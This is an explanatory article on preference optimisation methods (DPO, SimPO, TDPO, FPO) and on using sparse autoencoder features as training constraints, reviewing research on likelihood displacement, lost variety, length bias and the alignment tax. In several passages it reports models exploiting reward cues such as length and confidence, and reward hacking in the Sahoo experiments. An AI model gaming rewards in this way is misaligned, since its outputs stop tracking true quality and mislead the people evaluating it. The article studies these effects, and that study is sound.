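# Sparse autoencoder features as constraints in preference optimisation of language models

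## What are preference optimisation and sparse autoencoders?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it favours the answer people prefer. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate example answers. Most methods also limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, which they normally measure by the change in its output probabilities.

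A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a feature, and a feature often matches a concept people can name. Researchers built SAEs to interpret models. Since late 2024, some have also used them during training, adding a term or rule, called a feature-level constraint, that limits how the features may change. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the central example, Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), which combines parts of three earlier training methods with a public collection of SAEs.

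### From one preference pair to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (l for "losing"). For example, the prompt might be "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" One answer recommends cold water and salt straight away, and the other recommends a hot wash, which sets the stain. A human labeller picks the cold-water answer, so it becomes $y_w$ and the hot-wash answer becomes $y_l$. The label records only which answer the labeller preferred, without a score.

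To get from wins to scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. People choose the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on this.

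The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the policy, $\pi_\theta$, to score well on it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term is a KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the policy, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for keeping the policy close to it. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained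 on, so a policy that moves too far from the reference can get high but unreliable rewards. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

Running reinforcement learning on this objective is laborious, because the trainer has to keep sampling fresh answers from the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids it. Their starting point is that the objective has an exact solution:

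$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers probability 1/2 each, and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy picks the better answer 52% of the time with $\beta=10$, 73% with $\beta=1$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$.

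There is a snag, which is that $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer to the prompt, and estimating it is expensive. So Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers, and only the gap between the rewards counts. It cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model, and choosing the policy that makes the observed labels most likely gives the DPO loss:

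$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u)\big],\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The expectation is over the preference pairs in the training set. Training no longer requires a separate reward model or sampling. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality, because any reward function differs from one of this form only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Such a difference affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

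At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $u=0$ and every pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the cold-water answer by 2 and lowers that of the hot-wash answer by 3. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting for DPO, $u$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. With $\beta=0.01$ the log-probabilities would have to change ten times as much to reach the same loss, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model, even though the KL term no longer appears in the formula.

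A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, relative to the reference model, therefore get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, and the word is apt. DPO training never calculates a KL divergence. The reference model enters only through the probabilities it gives to the two answers in each pair. Yin and colleagues make this plainer by pulling the reference terms out of $u$:

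$$u=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}=\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

In effect, the reference model sets a margin that varies from pair to pair. The policy scores above zero on a pair only if it favours the winning answer by more than the reference model does. Because the reference model never changes, a trainer can compute and store every margin before training starts.

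### SimPO and TDPO

In spring 2024, SimPO removed the reference model from the DPO loss, while TDPO made the loss depend on it more. FPO takes its length normalisation from SimPO and the form of its constraint from TDPO.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, began from a mismatch. DPO trains a ratio of probabilities between two models, but when the finished model writes an answer there is only one model, and what guides the writing is roughly the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A policy can satisfy the DPO ranking while still finding the losing answer likelier. In their experiments, only about half of the training pairs ended up with the winning answer ahead on average log-probability after DPO. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) therefore uses that average as the reward:

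$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive margin, the same for every pair. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower totals, and dividing by length corrects for this. Say the cold-water answer has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −30, and the hot-wash answer has 10 tokens and a total of −20. The hot-wash answer has the higher total, but the cold-water answer has the higher average per token, −1.5 against −2.0. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero. The policy ranks the two answers correctly, but the scaled difference is no larger than the margin, so training on this pair still pushes the policy to widen it.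 Meng and colleagues found that $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well, and that answer quality first improved and then fell as they widened the margin.

SimPO has no KL term and no reference model during training, so its loss does not hold the policy near its starting point, and keeping drift small depends on the training conditions. Meng and colleagues nevertheless measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the natural robustness of large models against forgetting. They also tested SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. A version of Mistral-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. Yin and colleagues say that dropping the reference model makes training unstable,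 though they rely on other people's results for this.

Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) goes the other way. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, on film reviews with DPO and tracked its KL divergence from the reference. It grew much faster on the dispreferred answers than on the preferred ones. Their remedy adds up a KL divergence at every token position of an answer $y$:

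$$K(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{<t})\big)$$

Here $y^{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, so each term compares the two models' full probability distributions over the next token. Each term averages over the reference model's predictions (forward KL), whereas the RLHF objective averages over the policy's own answers (reverse KL). The sum becomes large when the policy assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model, which is why people associate forward KL with keeping variety.

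With $u$ as in DPO, the TDPO-1 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO\text{-}1}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta_1)\big],\qquad \delta_1=\beta K(y_l)-\beta K(y_w)$$

In the shirt example, with $u=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, suppose $K$ is 8 on the hot-wash answer and 3 on the cold-water answer. Then $\delta_1=0.5$, which cancels $u$ and puts the loss back at 0.69. Gradient descent can now reduce the loss by raising $u$ or by lowering the drift on the hot-wash answer, as intended. But $K(y_w)$ enters with the opposite sign, so gradient descent can also reduce the loss by *increasing* the drift on the cold-water answer, even though the term is meant to control drift.

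TDPO-2 repairs this with a stop-gradient, written sg:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO\text{-}2}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\alpha\,\delta_2)\big],\qquad \delta_2=\beta K(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta K(y_w)\big)$$

A stop-gradient keeps a number's value but makes the training software treat it as a constant when calculating how to change the weights. In the example, $K(y_w)$ still counts as 3 and $\delta_2$ is still 0.5, but the incentive to increase $K(y_w)$ is gone. Zeng and colleagues explain that letting the drift on preferred answers grow would speed up training, but that they preferred stability. The preferred answer's drift now serves as a baseline for the dispreferred answer's drift, and the added term directly affects only the latter, so TDPO-2 doesn't pull $K(y_w)$ down either. The extra coefficient $\alpha$ scales the whole term. Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5 after finding that values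 of 1 and above made the reward hard to improve.

| Method | Log-probability gap | Margin | Added KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | totals over the answer | from the reference model, different for each pair | none |
| SimPO | averages per token | fixed $\gamma$, no reference model | none |
| TDPO-1 | totals over the answer | from the reference model, different for each pair | yes, with gradients through both answers |
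| TDPO-2 | totals over the answer | from the reference model, different for each pair | yes, scaled by $\alpha$, with gradients through the dispreferred answer only |

On the Anthropic HH dialogue data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues report that adding the token-level term raised alignment accuracy from 59.4% for DPO to 60.1% for TDPO-1 and 67.3% for TDPO-2. Entropy, their measure of variety across 25 sampled answers, rose from 3.2 with DPO to 4.7 and 4.9. *TGDPO* (2025) introduces a rival token-level method and includes TDPO as a baseline on AlpacaEval 2 and two similar benchmarks, where TDPO performed very close to DPO. The gain in quality therefore looks doubtful outside the original experiments. The gain in entropy may still hold, since those benchmarks don't measure variety.

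The added term also compares complete next-token predictions, which means handling one probability for every vocabulary entry at every position. Yin and colleagues estimate that this comes to about 262 million numbers for a 1,024-token input to Gemma, Google's family of open models. FPO keeps the form of TDPO-2 but replaces $K$ with a distance between SAE features, only a few dozen of which are active at a time.

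### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. Single entries of this vector are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that individual neurons respond in unrelated contexts, probably because the model represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then lie along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the features by learning many more directions than the layer has dimensions and describing each activation vector with only a few of them.

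It has two halves. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes $M$ feature values, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the feature's value is the amount of that direction in the mix. The function $\phi$ decides which features count as active. Training minimises a sum of two terms that work against each other:

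$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction faithful, and the penalty $S$, with weight $\lambda$, keeps most features at zero. Early SAEs used a ReLU for $\phi$, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and an L1 penalty, which adds up the feature values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with L1. It penalises the size of a feature as well as its presence, so it pushes active features below their proper values (shrinkage). Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also reduces the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. The alternative, an L0 penalty, counts the active features.

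A two-dimensional example illustrates this. Suppose four features point right, up, left and down, along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the encoder measures how far an activation extends in each direction, with no biases. The activation (3, 0.2) then gives the raw values 3, 0.2, −3 and −0.2. A ReLU keeps the positive values and sets the others to zero, so the features are (3, 0.2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. If the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 for each active feature, these two features give a loss of 0.2. Dropping the small "up" feature raises the squared error to 0.04 but reduces the penalty to 0.1, so the sparser description has a lower loss of 0.14.

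The variants differ in how they drop it. A ReLU encoder can subtract 0.5 from every raw value, but this also cuts the "right" feature from 3 to 2.5 and raises the squared error to 0.29. A JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, it gives (3, 0, 0, 0). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied the TopK rule to language models. This rule keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so $k=1$ also gives (3, 0, 0, 0). It needs no sparsity penalty because $k$ fixes the number of active features.

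The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the features leave out, here the vector (0, 0.2). If the activation moved to (3, 0.4), the JumpReLU features would not change, which suggests a weakness in using features to limit drift.

JumpReLU and TopK give different results when a second direction becomes strong. If the activation moves to (3, 3.1), JumpReLU keeps both features active, at 3 and 3.1. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only "up", so "right" drops from 3 to 0 even though the activation is just as far to the right as before. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) makes the same point about a TopK SAE trained on GPT-4o activations, noting that TopK couples the features, whereas JumpReLU lets a researcher compute each one independently. A change in one TopK feature's value may therefore reflect a change in another feature.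 In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead fix the number of active features across a whole batch, so that some tokens get more and others fewer. They report better reconstructions than TopK and results comparable to JumpReLU.

### Gemma Scope and its successors

An SAE describes one site in one model, and training a good one takes a lot of computing power, which kept most researchers away from the technique until August 2024. That month, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. The collection covers every layer and sub-layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. The SAEs range in width from about 16,000 features to about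 a million, and each was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which few university groups could repeat. Because the SAEs were free to download, adding one to a training run now took only modest engineering work.

FPO uses SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Yin and colleagues report that in Gemma-2-2B fewer than 50 of the 16,000 features have significant values at a time, so comparing features takes much less computation than comparing output probabilities. Their background section describes an SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU. Lieberum and colleagues trained nearly all of the collection on base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. They trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of only the 9-billion-parameter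 model, and only at three layers. They also warn that researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE.

Other collections followed. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs of a modified TopK type, trained on all layers and sub-layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 features each. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also describes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a part of the network computes instead of reconstructing its activations. The most important change for preference optimisation is that every SAE in the new collection has a counterpart fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model, using answers the model itself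 had written to real user prompts. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team, which supplied most of the SAEs used in this research, also mentions that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs".

The newest large collection is Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which contains 14 groups of TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, covering all layers, with $k$ at 50 or 100. In one demonstration, the team took an answer to an English prompt that had switched into Chinese, ranked the active features, and found a strong one for Chinese text. Suppressing that feature removed the Chinese. The team also used such features in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All but one of the seven models are base models, so anyone who wants to constrain an instruction-tuned Qwen model will usually have to use SAEs trained on its base model.

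## What should a constraint on preference optimisation prevent?

A constraint should prevent particular kinds of damage rather than all drift from the reference model, since a policy that never moved away from that model would learn nothing. In the best-documented kinds of damage from preference optimisation, the policy becomes less likely to give the preferred answer, gives less varied answers, exploits cues such as length, or loses abilities it had before. Limits on output probabilities prevent some of this damage, but tightening them doesn't always help.

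### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both of them become less likely. Take the red-wine question again. Suppose the reference model gives the cold-water answer a probability of 0.40, the hot-wash answer 0.40, and all other answers together 0.20. With $\beta=0.1$, training could end in either of these ways:

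| | Cold water | Hot wash | All other answers | $u$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Displaced result | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Both results make the cold-water answer ten times as likely as the hot-wash answer, so $u=0.1\times\ln 10=0.23$ in both rows and the losses are identical. But in the displaced result, the cold-water answer is half as likely as before, and most of the total probability is now on unlabelled answers. These may include bad advice, such as using bleach, as well as acceptable answers.

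Training can reduce the loss while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, recorded a clear case while training GPT-2 Medium on 100 dialogue pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for dispreferred ones, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand epochs is far more than usual, but the average for preferred answers had already fallen to −280.5 after 100.

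Displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained three models this way, and the probability of the preferred token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. That shift is harmless, but when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

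This happens because a model scores each token by taking the inner product of its last hidden activation with that token's vector, and a DPO step moves the activation along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's. In an invented example, each vector has two entries, the first for how common a word is and the second for how much it expresses agreement. "No" is (1, −2), "Never" is (0, −3) and "Yes" is (1, 2). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1), and moving the activation by that amount changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as training requires, but if the three words started out equally likely, "Yes" now has 98% of the probability.

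For longer answers, the hidden activations at every position also matter. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{w,k},\ \sum_{k'}\mathbf{h}_{l,k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}\mathbf{h}_{w,k}\Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{w,k}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{l,k'}$ are the hidden activations at each position of the preferred and dispreferred answers. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. In experiments on subsets of 512 pairs, higher-scoring subsets produced larger falls in the preferred answers' log-probability, while low-scoring subsets produced rises. Edit distance, which counts how much of the wording differs, didn't predict the falls, so the model's internal activations are a better guide to the risk than the wording of a pair.

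Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two instruction-tuned models to refuse unsafe prompts, with pairs of answers the models had written themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, which resembles the "No" and "Never" case. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though refusing was the only aim. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

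In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why the KL constraint in DPO doesn't stop this. Write $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. The KL divergence is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,t\log t$ over all answers, and $t\log t$ is smallest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, not at $t=1$. This does no harm when the sum covers all possible answers, because their probabilities must sum to one and so can't all shrink. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective that sums the penalty only over the answers in the training pairs. Under that objective, the optimal policy cuts every labelled answer to about 37% of its reference probability or less, as long as some unlabelled answer has a reward at least as high.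 The proof covers optimal policies and not the path that training takes, but it shows how little the loss constrains answers outside the data.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using $\beta=0.01$. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. According to a GPT-4 judge, the DPO model beat its starting model 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. They then replaced $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. The win rate after four epochs was then 51.0%, and the preferred summaries still lost probability, but less than before. Changing the shape of a constraint on outputs can therefore reduce displacement, although the experiment doesn't prove that displacement caused the fall in quality.

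### Loss of variety

Lowering the probability of one answer also redistributes probability among the others. A gradient step that lowers a rejected token's log-probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of likely tokens rise the most. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the third is the rejected token. One step of size 1 on their scores changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, so the second token loses probability even though no label marked it as rejected.

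Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the end state, in which DPO takes probability away from every answer except the one the model is most confident in. If this were repeated often enough, the model would give nearly the same answer each time.

The resulting loss of variety has been explained more often than it has been measured. The gain in entropy that Zeng and colleagues reported for TDPO comes from one dataset and one model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with three values of $\beta$, the largest nearly eight times the smallest, and measured entropy per token on maths prompts. Entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three values, so strengthening the constraint did almost nothing for variety in that experiment.

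### Length, style and other cues

Preference labels don't record why an answer was preferred, so if longer answers win more often, a policy can reduce its loss by writing more, whether or not the extra text helps. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used pairs in which the preferred answers were about 200 words long and the rejected ones about 90. He averaged log-probabilities per token because otherwise length alone could have decided those pairs. Another cue remained after averaging, because the rejected answers also lacked numbers and dates. The labels therefore mixed presentation with factual content.

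The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit such a cue, but it limits the policy's response to real differences in quality just as much. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the longer one gets a reward 0.2 higher because the reward is biased towards length. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy makes the longer answer $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx7.4$ times as likely as the shorter one. A real improvement that raised the reward by 0.2 would have the same effect. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduces both factors to about 1.2.

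A more direct remedy is to penalise the cue itself. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples fresh answers during training, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. Runs without the penalty showed no change in confidence and no loss of accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects. The paper calls this reward bias substitution. The reward model still gives higher scores for several imperfect cues, and when one of them no longer raises the reward, training makes the model rely more on another.

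They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. The trained policy writes answers that aren't in the set, and the new bias may appear only in those answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend testing on answers from the trained policy and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. Their training experiment used an explicit reward model rather than DPO, but a constraint that keeps one SAE feature fixed could face the same difficulty, because it would leave the preference for correlated features unchanged.

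### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the fall in a model's general abilities that comes with alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the score on a general evaluation before training minus the score afterwards. They argue that one cause is interference, in which the weight changes that improve behaviour on the new data overlap with weight directions that support older abilities. They also mention other causes, including data quality and poorly chosen objectives.

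The tax can vary greatly between tasks. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO plus a supervised term on the preferred answers, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points at extracting three fields from a passage, by 3.52 points at writing tool calls in JSON, and by 30 points at routing, where the model had to reply with one of five bare labels. Routing's short replies also least resemble the long preferred answers, but Yuan tested only three tasks and doesn't claim that the difference in format caused the loss.

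Likelihood displacement can't easily explain the damage to routing, because the supervised term kept the preferred answers' log-probability roughly constant. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from lowering the rejected answers' log-probability. Preventing displacement was therefore not enough to prevent the tax. The experiment used one small model, trained only through low-rank additions in 8 of its 32 layers, and had no comparison run without the supervised term.

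It also shows that exact string matching can make a change in wording look like a lost ability. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to have fallen to 61.6% under exact matching, but it was 98.8% once the scorer accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

In mathematics the two problems may be connected. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier reports that DPO reduces performance on maths and reasoning, and notes that only a few answers to such questions are correct. Probability that shifts away from the preferred answer will therefore mostly go to wrong ones. The preference margin doesn't show this. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and performance on logic problems for LLaMA-2-7B across different values of $\beta$, so choosing the model with the largest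 margin would have tended to produce a worse reasoner.

### Is a stronger constraint safer?

There is good evidence that tying the policy to a reference model helps it keep old abilities. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, had a stronger model correct about 4,000 of Qwen3-8B's wrong maths answers with as few edits as possible. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the results using different methods and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers steadily reduced the IFEval score. DPO, which used both the corrected answers and the original wrong ones, kept the score stable, with a slight increase.

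DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning both in using rejected answers and in using a reference model. To separate the two, Lin and Han tested a hybrid that uses only the corrected answers but keeps DPO's reward:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r)\big],\qquad r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

The hybrid retained instruction-following as well as DPO did, so the benefit doesn't depend on rejected answers. This may be because supervised fine-tuning gives every answer the same gradient weight throughout training, whereas the hybrid's weight contains the factor $1-\sigma(r)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 once an answer's log-probability has risen by 30, so training effectively stops early on answers the policy has already learned.

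Sasaki and Sato offer another possible reason for DPO's milder side effects. They calculated, for a preference pair, the vector

$$\Phi=\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

at the start of training. Each entry belongs to one of the model's weights and gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the preference margin. Across five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91–95% of the entries were near zero. For supervised fine-tuning, which has only the preferred answer's gradient, the figure was 4–20%. Sasaki and Sato attribute the difference to cancellation: the two answers in a pair often share many tokens, and the gradients from shared tokens cancel when one subtracts them.

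Sasaki and Sato call $\Phi$ a gradient feature vector, but each of its entries concerns a weight that the model uses on every input, whereas an SAE feature is a direction in the activations for a particular token. Changing a few weights can alter many SAE features, so a sparse gradient doesn't show that DPO leaves most of them unchanged. It is also uncertain how much sparser the DPO vector is than the supervised one, because they don't state the cut-off for "near zero" and only the DPO vector includes the factor $\beta$. With a fixed cut-off and a small $\beta$, some of the difference would come from scale alone. On GPT-2, at least, they found that DPO updates for one task interfered 11 to 35 times less with another task than supervised updates did.

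A larger $\beta$ is not always better. Pollanen tested closely spaced values of $\beta$ on three families of 7-billion-parameter models, and Mistral-7B did well on logic problems only in a narrow band around $\beta=0.01$. Training at a high $\beta$ also caused losses of ability that persisted after he lowered $\beta$.

More strangely, Sahoo and colleagues found that policies that stayed closer to their reference model during DPO did more reward hacking when later trained online. They trained each of their three Qwen3-14B policies further on school maths problems, rewarding answers that scored well with a group of three small reward models. They measured reward hacking by adding up how far the growth in reward outpaced the growth in true accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the policy with the smallest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the policy with the largest $\beta$, which had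 stayed closest to its reference model.

The evidence for this is weak. The experiment used three values of $\beta$ and one model family, with no reported repeat runs. Three numbers fall into rising order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the online stage also grew with $\beta$, so the experiment changed two things at once. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of variety at high $\beta$, but the entropies they measured hardly differ, and the proof in their appendix shows entropy increasing with $\beta$, the opposite of their claim. The result is a reason to test conservative policies before further training, but it doesn't establish that conservatism usually backfires.

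### The case for constraining features

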